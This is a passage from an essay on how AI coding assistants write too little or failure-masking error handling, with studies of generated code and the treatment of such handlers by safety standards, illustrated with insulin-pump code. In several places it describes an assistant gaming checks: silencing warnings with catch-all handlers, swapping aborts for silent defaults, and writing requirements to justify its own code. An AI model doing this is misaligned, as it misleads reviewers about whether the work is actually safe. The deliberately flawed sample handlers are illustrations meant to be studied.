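Cloudflare had completed the work by May 2026 and described a fixed order of responses. The software rejects unreadable new configuration data and keeps the last version that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If no such version is available, the software either carries traffic with reduced functionality ("fails open") or refuses it (fails closed). Teams reviewed each failure case to choose between the two. Most configuration changes now also roll out gradually, and monitoring can reverse them automatically.

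Failing stale resembles the insulin function that kept returning 250, but yesterday's list of bot traits is nearly as useful as today's, whereas relying on an old glucose reading can be dangerous within the hour. Another difference is that Cloudflare's engineers find out that the new file failed.

Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests could continue when a check failed. It also promised to spread data in stages, put new code behind switches that are off by default, and improve its static analysis and testing of error handling. Failing open suits some checks better than others. A quota check that fails open may let a customer use more computing than it paid for, while an authorisation check that fails open may let a stranger read somebody's files. Google's report did not specify which checks would fail open.

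Both companies' remedies are specified fallbacks, and Cloudflare explicitly pairs its own with logging and monitoring. That makes them closer to degraded modes than to the masking patterns. The difference is easy to miss in code. These three lines of simplified Rust, which are not Cloudflare's, each load a configuration file in a different way.

```rust
let a = load(file).unwrap();                // abort on an error
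let b = load(file).unwrap_or_default();     // use an empty list, report nothing
let c = load(file).unwrap_or_else(|e| { alert(e); last_good() });

// report it, use the last good list
```

Cloudflare now forbids `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. An assistant could satisfy that rule with the second line, which replaces an abort with a silent fallback. The third line needs a stored list that somebody has validated and an alert that reaches somebody. The assistant cannot supply either by editing this line alone.

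### Missing checks in generated code

There is more systematic evidence that assistants check too little than Karpathy's posts or Twiss's ten trials. In *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) gave four models 230 Java tasks from open-source projects. Each task came with a description, some surrounding code and a human developer's solution. The researchers discarded programs that did not compile, roughly a quarter to a third for each model, and compared the rest with the human solutions.

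They counted conditions, meaning the smallest true-or-false tests in `if`, `for` and `while` statements, such as `x > 5`. If A is the set of conditions in the model's code and B the set in the human's, their robustness index is

RRI = (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B|) / |B| − 1

The first term counts conditions that both versions share, and the second counts extra ones in the model's code. A negative index means the model's code is "less robust". On average, the index was negative for 43.1% of the programs, zero for 42.9% and positive for 14.1%.

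The researchers set α to 1. Because the shared and extra conditions together make up all the conditions in the model's code, the index simplifies to |A| / |B| − 1. It counts a loop condition the same as a safety check, and the same as a check that masks a failure, such as `if (reading == null) return 0;`. The index is negative whenever the model wrote fewer conditions than the human, so the 43.1% is the share of programs with fewer conditions than the human version, not the share that mishandled an error.

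Li and colleagues also read 400 of the low-scoring programs by hand, which is better evidence that something was missing. They sorted the problems into nine patterns. About 90% of the problems were missing checks on whether a value was null, equalled a special value such as zero, lay within a range or had the right true-or-false setting. Missing null checks were the most common. About 70% of the problems were in the first line of the function, where a careful programmer validates the input.

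Missing exception handling was rare by comparison. The table shows both measures for the programs that compiled.

| Model | Conditions per program, model | Conditions per program, human | Programs with try-catch, model | Programs with try-catch, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 1.39 | 2.04 | 2% | 3% |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 1.40 | 2.10 | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 1.62 | 2.10 | 1% | 3% |
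| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.78 | 2.02 | 3% | 3% |

These models show no sign of overusing exception handling. They wrote `try` blocks about as often as people did, and they wrote too few conditions. The try-catch figures are weak evidence, though, because 3% of about 160 programs is only about five. They also measure how often a handler appeared, not what it did with the error.

The models often came close to writing the missing check. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol, and this study always used the most probable one. In 69% of the places where an `if` was missing, `if` was among the model's top three choices. Li and colleagues therefore built a tool that makes `if` more probable when it already ranks near the top. For the smallest DeepSeekCoder model, the tool cut the share of less robust programs from 56.5% to 35.7%.

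The main reason for caution is that all four models date from 2024 and have at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the commercial assistants that programmers complain about. Within each family, the larger model did better.

Later work suggests that larger models still omit checks. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a large comparison across models and programming languages, reports that even the larger commercial models frequently fail because of weak input handling and missing boundary checks. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) used static analysis on changes to open-source projects and found 159 issues in GPT-4o's code, 160% more than in the human versions. These included null pointer errors, but the largest group was unsafe conversions between data types, which are similar to the Ariane problem. Qwen3-Coder's code had 13% fewer issues than the human code, apparently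 mainly because many of its changes were empty or incomplete. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), which had models write scripts for construction safety, also reports a general lack of basic error handling.

Such studies find missing checks more easily than masked failures. A missing null check tends to cause a crash or leave a pattern that a static analyser recognises, whereas a program that masks a failure appears to work but gives a wrong answer. *Unreliable in Practice?* leaves incorrect outputs out of its analysis. Missing checks could therefore outnumber masked failures in the counts even if masking were just as common.

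### CodeRabbit's comparison of pull requests

The most quoted industry figures come from CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code-review tool and so benefits if AI-written code looks risky. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compared 470 open-source pull requests (code changes submitted for review before merging), of which the company classed 320 as written with AI and 150 as human. The AI group had 10.83 issues per pull request, about 1.7 times the human group's 6.45. Gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI group, and CodeRabbit listed null checks, early returns and exception logic as typical omissions.

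CodeRabbit inferred authorship from traces such as commit messages, and it concedes that AI may have written some of the "human" code. Such mislabelling would usually make the two groups look more alike, so it doesn't explain the difference. Pull request size might explain it, because the company counted issues per pull request rather than per line. If the AI pull requests were longer, they would have more issues even at the same quality.

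The error-handling figure has also been reported with the opposite meaning. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* (2026), an article that CodeRabbit sponsored, describes the same research but lists among its alarming findings that AI pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors and exceptions". That would mean assistants check too much, rather than too little as in the original announcement. The announcement's version is the more natural reading, because the study counted problems and a missing null check is a problem. But unless CodeRabbit publishes the individual findings in this category, the figure is weak support for either side.

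### How an assistant can do both

Complaints that AI-written code has too little error handling and complaints that it has too much can both be right, because they usually concern different lines of code.

```python
def correction(glucose, settings):
    try:
        dose = (glucose - settings["target"]) / settings["sensitivity"]
        return max(0, dose)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

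Suppose someone types a sensitivity of 5 instead of 50. At a glucose reading of 250, the function returns 28 units, ten times the right dose. Python raises no exception because the arithmetic is valid, and the function never checks whether the sensitivity is plausible. If the sensitivity is missing, Python does raise an exception, but the handler turns it into a dose of 0, which is also the correct result for a patient who needs no insulin. The function should check that the sensitivity is plausible and should not include this handler.

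Li and colleagues' index would score this function low because it contains no conditions. A search for broad exception handlers would flag it for catching errors too broadly. Each method would find one real defect and miss the other, so a study that uses only one method cannot show which defect is more common.

The two defects can also have a common cause. A programmer who hasn't worked out which inputs could be wrong can't write specific checks, but can still wrap the whole calculation in a catch-all. De Pádua and Shang interpreted generic handlers in human code similarly. An assistant that sees only part of a system often has the same problem. For example, the plausible range for a patient's sensitivity may be in a clinical document that nobody gave it.

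Training on test results, which can reward silent defaults, could also explain both complaints. If no test includes a mistyped sensitivity, adding a range check earns no reward. A model trained this way would learn to catch only the errors that occur in its training environment. Nobody has tested this explanation either, but it does not assume that assistants are generally too cautious or too careless.

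The programming language affects which defect a reviewer sees. In Java or Rust, a forgotten check often ends in an exception or an abort, as it did at Cloudflare, but in C it can mask the failure.

Correcting missing checks can worsen failure masking. When Li and colleagues applied their tool to Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the number of conditions per program rose from 1.97 to 5.40, against 2.03 in the human code, while the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. The researchers also tried a prompt for robust code, with instructions to validate inputs and check boundaries, but also to "avoid throwing exceptions if possible". A model that followed the whole prompt might write code that checks for the sensitivity and returns 0 when it is missing, instead of raising an error.

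## The case that existing safety standards already deal with it

People who hold the third view may agree that assistants write bad error handling, but they think it matters little for safety-critical products. They argue that safety standards apply to the software and the evidence behind it, whoever wrote the code, and already exclude error handling that nobody can explain. A manufacturer that follows its standards should therefore find code that invents a glucose reading, even if a language model wrote it.

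MISRA, a collaboration of manufacturers, suppliers, consultancies and academics, publishes widely used coding rules for embedded systems. Rozenau (2025) writes in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* that MISRA holds code from language models to the same standards as code written by people. According to Rozenau, its committee thinks AI-written code needs extra scrutiny, and static analysis, peer review and unit tests are mandatory for it. Rozenau works for Parasoft, which sells tools that check code against such rules. On Parasoft's podcast, Rozenau said that MISRA wrote the rules for human developers and that AI doesn't necessarily follow them.

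Coding rules like MISRA's cover individual lines of source code, while process standards cover how a team specifies, builds and tests a whole product. The argument that existing standards already deal with failure masking is much stronger for process standards than for coding rules, because an error handler that masks failures can comply with nearly every coding rule that applies to it.

### Whether it matters who wrote the code

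MISRA's own guidance on generated code is older than AI assistants. It deals with generators that take a diagram of a control system, which engineers draw in a program such as Simulink, and translate it into C. MISRA (2025), which doesn't discuss language models, explains that such generators can also produce undesirable code, so similar criteria can apply to generated and hand-written code.

MISRA relaxes some rules for generated code. In eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Jill Britton of the tool supplier Perforce describes separate guidelines for code that no human reads or modifies. A rule against confusing the letter l with the digit 1 serves no purpose there. Programmers read and edit much of the code an assistant writes, so the relaxed rules don't apply to that code.

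Code that an agent writes and nobody reads differs from code generated from a diagram, because engineers can simulate the diagram before any code exists. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 then requires back-to-back testing, in which they run the diagram and the generated code on the same test cases and compare the results. Engineers can't run a prompt to find out what the code should have done when a sensor failed.

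The standards therefore mostly treat code the same way regardless of who or what wrote it, and the exceptions depend on what else the team can check the code against. Tool qualification, the evidence that a development tool can be trusted when nobody fully checks its output, is a separate matter.

### Rules on return values

Here is a failure-masking handler in C for the insulin controller.

```c
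int get_glucose(void)
{
    int glucose = 0;
    int status = read_glucose(sensor, &glucose);   /* 0 means success */
    if (status != 0) {
        glucose = 110;                             /* typical value */
    }
    return glucose;
}
```

If the sensor stops replying, the function returns 110, which is also the controller's target. A patient whose true glucose level is 250 then gets no insulin and sees a reading of 110.

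Two MISRA C guidelines apply directly to this code. Rule 17.7 requires the caller to use the value that a function returns. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 17.7* explains that a programmer who doesn't need the value can deliberately discard it by converting it to `void`. Directive 4.7 is stricter because the program must also test any error information a function reports, according to MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 D4.7*. MISRA classes the directive as required, so a project needs a documented justification to depart from it. The current edition is MISRA C:2025, according to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*. It added four rules, and Rozenau's list of them includes none about error handling.

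The handler complies with both guidelines. It stores the status, tests it and acts on the result.

Neither guideline covers what the program does after the test. The closest match is *CWE-390*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by the non-profit MITRE. *CWE-390* describes software that detects an error and takes no action. One of its examples checks whether a memory request failed and then does nothing inside the `if`. The table applies both guidelines and *CWE-390* to four versions of the sensor call.

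| Version | Rule 17.7 | Directive 4.7 | CWE-390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_glucose(sensor, &glucose);` | Breaks it | Breaks it | No match, because the caller never detects the error |
| `(void)read_glucose(sensor, &glucose);` | Complies | Breaks it | No match, for the same reason |
| `if (status != 0) { }` | Complies | Complies | Matches |
| `if (status != 0) { glucose = 110; }` | Complies | Complies | No literal match, because the code does take an action |

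Each version of the code looks more careful than the one above it, but the patient is no better off. The last version may be the worst. If the driver doesn't change `glucose`, the first three leave it at 0, which would at least look wrong to a nurse.

MITRE's advice on fixing CWE-390 is more useful than its definition of the weakness. MITRE recommends that after an error, a program should correct the problem and try again, alert the user and continue, or alert the user and shut down cleanly. The handler does none of these, so a reviewer who applied the advice would reject it, although a tool that only looks for empty blocks would not flag it.

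Automatic checks can also be narrower than the rules they enforce. The compiler company IAR splits Directive 4.7 into several checks. For *MISRAC2012-Dir-4.7_a*, IAR's example of correct code stores the result of a memory request in a variable and never tests it. *MISRAC2012-Dir-4.7_b* also requires the program to test the result with an `if`. MathWorks describes its check as covering "sensitive standard functions", so it may not cover a manufacturer's own sensor driver.

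*The Power of Ten*, ten rules that Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published in 2006, comes closer to the problem. Holzmann requires callers to check return values and functions to check their parameters. He lets programmers ignore a return value by explicitly casting it to `void`, but asks for a comment where the reason is doubtful. He also notes that errors often have to be passed up the call chain. The insulin function can't do this, because its only output is a number and 110 is a valid one.

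Holzmann also asks for an average of at least two assertions per function. An assertion checks for something that should never happen. If it fails, the program must take an explicit recovery action, such as returning an error to the caller. Suppose an assistant adds this line before the final `return`.

```c
assert(glucose >= 40 && glucose <= 400);
```

The assertion would catch a handler that masks a failure with a crude substitute such as 0, but the invented 110 passes because it is plausible.

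The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University publishes another widely used set, the CERT coding standards. The rule *ERR33-C. Detect and handle standard library errors* covers functions that come with the C language, such as those for files and memory, so it doesn't apply to `read_glucose`. But IAR's *CERT-ERR33-C_a* describes the aim as handling all errors "in accordance with an error-handling policy". Whether 110 is acceptable then depends on the policy the team wrote beforehand.

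### Rules on exceptions

The same function in C++ might look like this.

```cpp
int get_glucose()
{
    try {
        return sensor.query();
    } catch (...) {          // any exception at all
        return 110;
    }
}
```

A catch-all handler like this one is the most recognisable masking pattern, yet several C++ rules recommend catch-alls in certain places. MISRA C++:2023 Rule 18.3.1, which SonarSource's *C++ static code analysis* reproduces, advises programmers to put one in `main`, the function where a program starts. If no handler matches an exception, the program terminates, and whether its clean-up code runs first depends on the compiler. In an infusion pump, that code might be what stops the motor. A handler in `main`, described in the rule as a "last-ditch catch-all", ensures that the program ends in a consistent way.

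Other C++ rules are similar. MathWorks' *AUTOSAR C++14 Rule A15-3-3* describes a car industry guideline that requires such handlers in `main` and in each task's main function. SEI CERT's rule ERR51-CPP requires programs to handle every exception so that they can shut down in a controlled way even if they can't recover. MISRA C++ also advises against calling functions that terminate the program, which includes calling `abort()` at the first sign of trouble.

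These rules allow code inside the program to fail fast. An exception can pass from the sensor function through all its callers to `main`, which alerts somebody and puts the hardware in a safe state. The rules place the catch-all in `main` because `main` has no caller to inform. A catch-all in `get_glucose` takes the decision about how to respond away from callers that could have sounded an alarm.

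However, Rule 18.3.1 doesn't forbid the handler in `get_glucose`, and can even encourage it. The checker described in MathWorks' *MISRA C++:2023 Rule 18.3.1* reports a violation when `main` calls a function that can raise an exception and nothing handles the exception. Once `get_glucose` catches and discards all its exceptions, the warning for that call disappears. An AI assistant asked to clear the warnings could do so by adding this handler.

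The rule also doesn't specify what a catch-all should do. In one of MISRA's examples of compliant code, the handler contains only the comment "Handle unexpected exceptions", and the program then returns 0, the usual code for success. The comment is clearly a placeholder for real handling. But MISRA classes the rule as decidable, meaning that a tool can always determine whether code complies. This is possible only because the rule covers only whether a handler exists and whether exceptions can escape. A tool could not determine whether the response is safe for a patient. Qt's *MISRA C++:2023 (TC1:2026) Supported From Day One* explains that a 2026 correction to MISRA C++:2023 added no guidelines.

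Some coding guidelines do rule out the handler. AUTOSAR Rule A15-3-4 allows catch-all handlers only in `main`, in the main functions of tasks, in functions that isolate independent components, and around calls to outside code that doesn't follow the guidelines. The rule therefore doesn't allow one in an ordinary sensor function. MISRA C++:2023, which replaced the AUTOSAR guidelines, has no equivalent limit.

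MITRE's *CWE-396* covers overly broad handlers and explains why they get worse with time. If someone later changes the sensor code to raise a new type of exception, the old handler will silently catch it too. In the insulin controller, the new exception might mean "sensor expired" or "wrong patient", and the handler would produce 110 in either case.

The rule that best describes the defect is for another language, Java. SEI CERT's *ERR00-J. Do not suppress or ignore checked exceptions* requires each handler to recover, pass the exception on or raise a more suitable one. The program may continue only if the assumptions the rest of the code relies on still hold. Printing the error and carrying on counts as suppression. By that standard, returning 110 is a violation, because the controller assumes that a glucose value came from the patient.

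| Rule or catalogue entry | `catch (...)`, returns 110 | `catch (const Timeout&)`, returns 110 |
|---|---|---|
| MISRA C++:2023 Rule 18.3.1 | No objection | No objection to this handler |
| SEI CERT ERR51-CPP | Complies | Complies if `main` handles the rest |
| AUTOSAR A15-3-4 | Breaks it | Complies |
| CWE-396 | Matches | No match |
| SEI CERT ERR00-J, applied by analogy | Breaks it | Breaks it |

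The last column shows what happens if a programmer or an assistant narrows the handler to catch only the expected exception. This is normally good practice and satisfies the two texts that discourage broad handlers, but a sensor timeout still produces an invented reading.

Only ERR00-J prohibits both versions, and a tool can't reliably enforce it. SEI CERT says that finding suppressed exceptions is straightforward, but soundly determining which of them break the rule is infeasible. The rule allows suppression in some cases, such as when a program fails to close a file and the failure can't affect anything later.

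### Two opposite mistakes under one heading

Security catalogues have not always separated missing checks from masked failures. On 28 October 2026, MITRE made *CWE-391*, its entry for "unchecked error condition", obsolete because analysts had variously used it for code that never checks a return value, for empty handlers and for exceptions that nothing catches. MITRE now directs analysts to separate entries. Anyone who uses older CWE-391 labels to count weaknesses in AI-written code will therefore mix two complaints about assistants, that they check too little and that they hide errors.

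The 2025 Top Ten from OWASP, a web security non-profit, also groups them in a new category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses in it, including uncaught exceptions, overly broad handlers and ignored errors. The category therefore covers both code that lets a program crash and code that prevents a crash in the wrong way. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* explains that it applies to software that fails to prevent, identify or properly respond to unusual situations.

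The category also includes "failing open". Treating that as a mistake makes sense for a login page, where refusing access is nearly always safe, but it doesn't settle what an insulin pump or a steering system should do. OWASP's list isn't legally binding for medical devices or cars, and their manufacturers have to look to the process standards.

### What "defensive programming" means in a safety standard

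Programmers often call code "defensive" if it keeps running whatever happens, and Højmark and colleagues used the word in roughly this sense. Safety standards recommend defensive programming, and an assistant that knows the everyday meaning could easily misread that recommendation.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software and grades techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). The levels run from 1 to 4 and rise with the amount of risk the system has to remove. The 2010 edition gives these grades to three techniques for dealing with errors.

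| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Defensive programming | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Graceful degradation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission and agree it with the assessor.

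Part 7 of the standard describes defensive programming as writing software that detects abnormal control flow, data flow or data values while it runs, and reacts to them in a predetermined and acceptable way. The masking handlers detect the abnormal condition, but the programmer or assistant decided on the reaction only when typing 110, and nobody responsible for the patient's safety accepted it.

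The definition allows substitute values. A controller may reuse old readings for up to 20 minutes, as one commercial pump does, if the team decided on this beforehand and can justify it.

Masking also weakens the other defences that Part 7 recommends, such as checking that values lie in a possible range, that inputs are physically plausible and that outputs have had the intended effect. In the insulin controller, software might reject glucose values below 40 and sudden jumps, and might confirm from the pump's motor that the insulin went in. An invented 110 passes the range check, and also the jump check if the last real reading was 115. The motor check doesn't help either, because the pump correctly delivers a dose of zero. The later checks could have detected the fault only from the sensor's failure to reply, which the handler has hidden.

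Graceful degradation means dropping less important functions after a failure so that the more important ones can continue. Someone has to rank the functions beforehand. For the insulin pump, a steady background supply of insulin ranks above automatic corrections, and an alarm ranks above the trend graph. An AI assistant editing one piece of the code usually doesn't have this ranking, and `return 110` keeps every function running on false data.

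### What the process standards require

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers car software, ties error handling to the safety analysis. Engineers have to specify software safety requirements that cover, among other things, how the software detects faults, indicates them and limits their effects. They then choose mechanisms that meet them. The 2018 edition lists ways to detect errors, including range checks, plausibility checks and monitoring, and ways to respond, including graceful degradation and switching a function off to reach a safe state. It also recommends defensive techniques in the code, most strongly at the two highest of its four integrity levels.

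The standard also requires engineers to work out how long a fault can last before it may cause a hazardous event, and the system must respond sooner than that. Suppose the sensor that measures how hard a driver turns the wheel fails, and the analysis allows 50 milliseconds. Software could meet that limit by reusing the last value for 20 milliseconds, then switching off the power assistance with a warning. It could not meet the limit if it kept reusing the value indefinitely, even if every line followed MISRA.

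Aviation has the strictest rules against error handling that nobody can explain. DO-178C, the guidance regulators accept for aircraft software, ranks software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At levels A to C, a team has to trace source code to detailed requirements and those requirements to code. If an AI assistant adds a line that returns 250 knots when an airspeed sensor fails, one of three things should happen.

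- The team finds a requirement that specifies 250 knots, and the line stays.
- The team decides that the behaviour is needed although no higher requirement asks for it. It becomes a derived requirement, which the team has to send to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft system.
- Nobody can justify the line. DO-178C calls it extraneous code, and the team has to deal with it, normally by removing it.

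DO-178C also calls for robustness tests, which expose the software to abnormal inputs and conditions. Testers derive the expected results from the requirements, so if no requirement covers a failed airspeed sensor, a test may show only that the software kept running.

Tracing can miss a masked failure if people do it too coarsely. A requirement such as "the function provides the current airspeed" could cover a whole function, including the line that returns a made-up 250 knots, unless a reviewer notices that a made-up speed isn't the current one. Tracing also loses much of its value if somebody writes the requirements from the finished code. An assistant that writes the handler could also write the requirement "return 250 knots if the sensor fails" and link the two. DO-178C treats that as a derived requirement, but somebody has to recognise it as one and send it to the safety assessors.

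Medical device makers use ISO 14971, which covers risk management for the whole device, together with IEC 62304, which covers its software. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers identify hazards and control the risks, preferably by making the design itself safe, then by protective measures such as alarms, and only then by warnings and instructions. They must check that each control works and hasn't introduced a new hazard. Even the well-designed fallback to a preset basal rate needs this check, because background insulin can harm a patient whose glucose is already falling.

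IEC 62304 applies this to code. For software that could contribute to injury, manufacturers have to identify how each software item might lead to a hazardous situation, including through its own defects or a hardware failure. They document the chain from the hazardous situation to the software item, the specific cause, the risk control and the evidence that the control works. For the highest class, the criteria for accepting a unit of code include fault handling where relevant. When a manufacturer sets the class, it has to assume that the software will fail, so it can't choose a lower class by arguing that a bad handler would rarely run.

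The standard also covers later changes, which matters because AI assistants often edit existing code. Manufacturers have to analyse whether a change adds a new way to cause harm or interferes with an existing risk control. If an assistant adds `return 110` while fixing something else, the alarm for a lost sensor may no longer sound, even though the alarm code is unchanged. A proper change analysis would reveal this, provided the analyst notices the extra line.

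### The requirement that rules out the handler

Coding rules don't cover this case because 110 is wrong only in relation to what the device is supposed to do. Two safety requirements, invented for this example, would cover it.

1. If the sensor provides no valid reading within 5 seconds, `get_glucose` returns the status INVALID and no glucose value.
2. Within 10 seconds of an INVALID status, the controller sounds an alarm and switches to the preset basal rate.

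A tester now unplugs the sensor, and the C and C++ handlers both fail because they return 110. Changing the number wouldn't fix them, because a function that returns a single `int` can't also return a separate status. To meet the requirement, the programmer has to change what the function returns, as in the earlier version with a `Reading`.

The requirement works equally well for human-written and AI-written code, which is the best argument for the third view. But someone has to think of a fault before they can write a requirement for it. The Ariane 5 navigation units stopped after an exception because their specification required it, so code that followed its requirements still destroyed the rocket. Catch-all handlers make it harder to write adequate requirements because they also respond to errors that nobody foresaw.

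A team can partly cover unforeseen errors with a general rule that no function may replace missing or failed data unless a written requirement specifies the substitute, the signal and the time limit. Existing standards leave room for such a rule; DO-178C, for example, expects each project to define its own coding standards. Every silent fallback would then be a violation until somebody justified it, including an assistant's unexplained substitute value of 110, even if nobody had predicted that sensor failure.

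Checking the rule still takes a person or tool that recognises 110 as a substitute. MISRA warns that compliance with its guidelines "does not in itself ensure error-free robust software". The standards give a reviewer good grounds to reject a masking handler, but the reviewer has to notice it first, which gets harder as an assistant writes more of them.

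## How often assistants write failure-masking code

Researchers have counted broad exception handlers more often than masked failures because static analysers can find the handlers. The largest count shows that assistants write many broad handlers in Python, but it doesn't show that they write more than people do. The evidence on that comparison differs by language and by model.

### 41,374 broad handlers

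The count comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* by Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026). They searched public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars for commits (saved sets of code changes) with traces of an AI assistant, such as a bot's login or a line naming the assistant as co-author. Their final set has 302,579 commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 repositories. The number of AI commits grew sharply from mid-2025, and the data end in early 2026.

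The researchers ran static analysers on each changed Python, JavaScript or TypeScript file as it stood before and after the commit. They counted a problem as introduced only if it was absent before the commit and appeared on a line that the commit changed. This keeps them from blaming an assistant for a handler that a person had written earlier in the same file. They left out tests and other files that don't reflect production code.

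The assistants introduced 484,366 problems. Broad exception handling was the largest class, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all problems and 14.9% of those in Python. Unused arguments came second in Python, with 24,357.

One of the handlers was in ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages. Claude Code had changed how the program loads stored information about a page.

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
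        data = json.load(f)
except:          # no type given, so this catches everything
    pass
```

If the file is damaged, the program continues without the information and reports nothing. A bare `except:` is broader than `except Exception` because it also catches the exception Python raises when a user presses Ctrl-C to stop the program. A commit fixed this handler within a few hours, and its title mentions review comments from cubic-dev-ai, an automated code reviewer.

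### How to read the count

The 41,374 broad handlers in 302,579 commits work out to about 14 per 100 commits. Only 9.1% of commits introduced a problem of any kind, so the handlers came from at most that share of commits, and some commits must have added more than one. Commits that introduced problems averaged more than 17 problems each. The 302,579 commits also include some that changed only JavaScript or TypeScript, where the Python analyser had nothing to check. The rate for commits that changed Python code must therefore be higher, but the published totals don't show by how much.

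Liu and colleagues class broad handlers as code smells, which are weaknesses that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). We can infer little about error handling from this, because a commit that deletes ten unused variables and adds five broad handlers also lowers the total.

Of the problems that the team could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the repository. This figure has the same limitation, because it covers all types of problem. Broad handlers might last longer than average because they rarely cause a visible fault, or disappear sooner because analysers flag them. Just over half of the traced problems were also less than three months old. A problem counted as gone even if someone had deleted or rewritten the whole file, so its disappearance doesn't always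 mean that somebody noticed it.

Two of the researchers checked 99 randomly chosen problems by hand and judged 85.9% of them to be real. That sample also covered all types of problems.

The biggest gap is that Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a human comparison. Developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so apparently human commits would contain unlabelled AI code, and the researchers thought an unreliable baseline could bias the results. Their reasoning is sound, but without a comparison, 41,374 could be more or fewer than people would have written in the same commits.

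### What the analyser's rule detects

The study checked Python code with Pylint, which has two checks that fit the label "broad exception handling". One flags a bare `except:`, and the other flags handlers for very general types such as `Exception`. Neither check flags a handler that itself raises an exception. The ArchiveBox handler is a bare `except:`, and the published total probably combines both kinds.

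Pylint therefore checks how much a handler catches and whether it raises an exception, but not whether anyone learns of the error. It would flag this outermost routine of the insulin controller.

```python
def main():
    try:
        run_controller()
    except Exception as err:
        alarm.sound("Controller error. Check your glucose with a meter.")
        event_log.save(err)
        pump.run_preset_basal()
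```

The handler is broad because it must handle unforeseen errors. It does not mask failures, because it alerts the patient, keeps a record and starts a response that the patient and clinician agreed on. The table compares it with the five masking patterns described at the start.

| Code | Does Pylint flag it as broad? | Does it mask the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| `except Exception`, then `pass` | Yes | Yes |
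| `except Exception`, then `return 0` | Yes | Yes |
| `patient.get("sensitivity", 50)` | No | Yes |
| `except PumpError`, then a log entry and "delivered" | No | Yes |
| `except TimeoutError`, then invented readings | No | Yes |
| The handler in `main` above | Yes | No |

A broad handler is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for masking. If B is the number of broad handlers, s the share of them that mask a failure, and N the number of masked failures that involve no broad handler, the total is

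M = sB + N

Liu and colleagues measured B, but their figures contain no estimate of s or N, so M could be well below or well above 41,374.

### Generated Java and C++

Studies of other languages can be less relevant to masking than they appear. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, gave 4,442 Java tasks to five models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and OpenCoder-8B. They checked the code against about 550 SonarQube rules and described generic exceptions as a common weakness. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler all work for Sonar, which sells SonarQube, and they conclude that AI-written code needs static analysis.

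The cited rule concerns code that throws a generic exception, such as `throw new Exception()`, not code that catches one. Throwing a generic exception reports the failure without identifying its type. It can still encourage masking in the calling code. If a Java method declares that it may throw `Exception`, its callers must either catch that general type or pass it on, so they can't handle only the errors they expect.

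Two other figures in the study are more relevant to failure masking. Exception-handling smells made up less than 0.1% of each model's code smells, or about five or fewer per model. Exception-handling bugs were more common, at 12% to 17% of each model's bugs. That is roughly 36 to 70 per model, or at most 1.6 per 100 tasks. Sabra and colleagues say this class of bug can include both handlers that catch too much and don't react properly and code that disregards exceptions it should handle. Their figures don't separate the two, and the study has no human comparison group.

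There is less evidence for C++. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (Umer, 2025) tested five chatbots with one request each for a program that calculates checksums, which are short codes for detecting corrupted data. The request said that the code should be "100% compliant" with MISRA C++, but none of the programs complied.

| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations of MISRA C++:2008 |
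|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 |

None of the 20 rules that the programs broke concerns exceptions. The most common violation was an implicit conversion between signed and unsigned numbers, and many others concerned variables that the programmer could have marked as constant. A checksum routine has no sensor, file or network connection that might fail, so the models had little opportunity to mask failures. Umer also used the 2008 edition of the rules, although MISRA had published a new one in 2023.

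Umer gave ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini one violation each to fix, along with the text of the rule, and all three succeeded. Gemini's violation was in error handling. Its program caught an exception, printed a message and immediately returned 1, the usual code for failure, but the 2008 rules allow a function only one exit, at its end. Gemini stored the 1 in a variable and returned it at the end, so the program still reported the failure. Deleting the early `return 1` would also have satisfied the rule and given the same violation count, but the program would then have returned 0, meaning success.

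### Comparisons with human code

People wrote broad handlers long before AI assistants existed. *CatchAll* (2026), a paper about generating exception handlers with language models, lists earlier studies of exception handling in Java libraries, Android apps, operating systems, cloud services and embedded software. De Pádua and Shang examined Java and C# projects and found that 31.9% of handlers in the median project caught a generic type.

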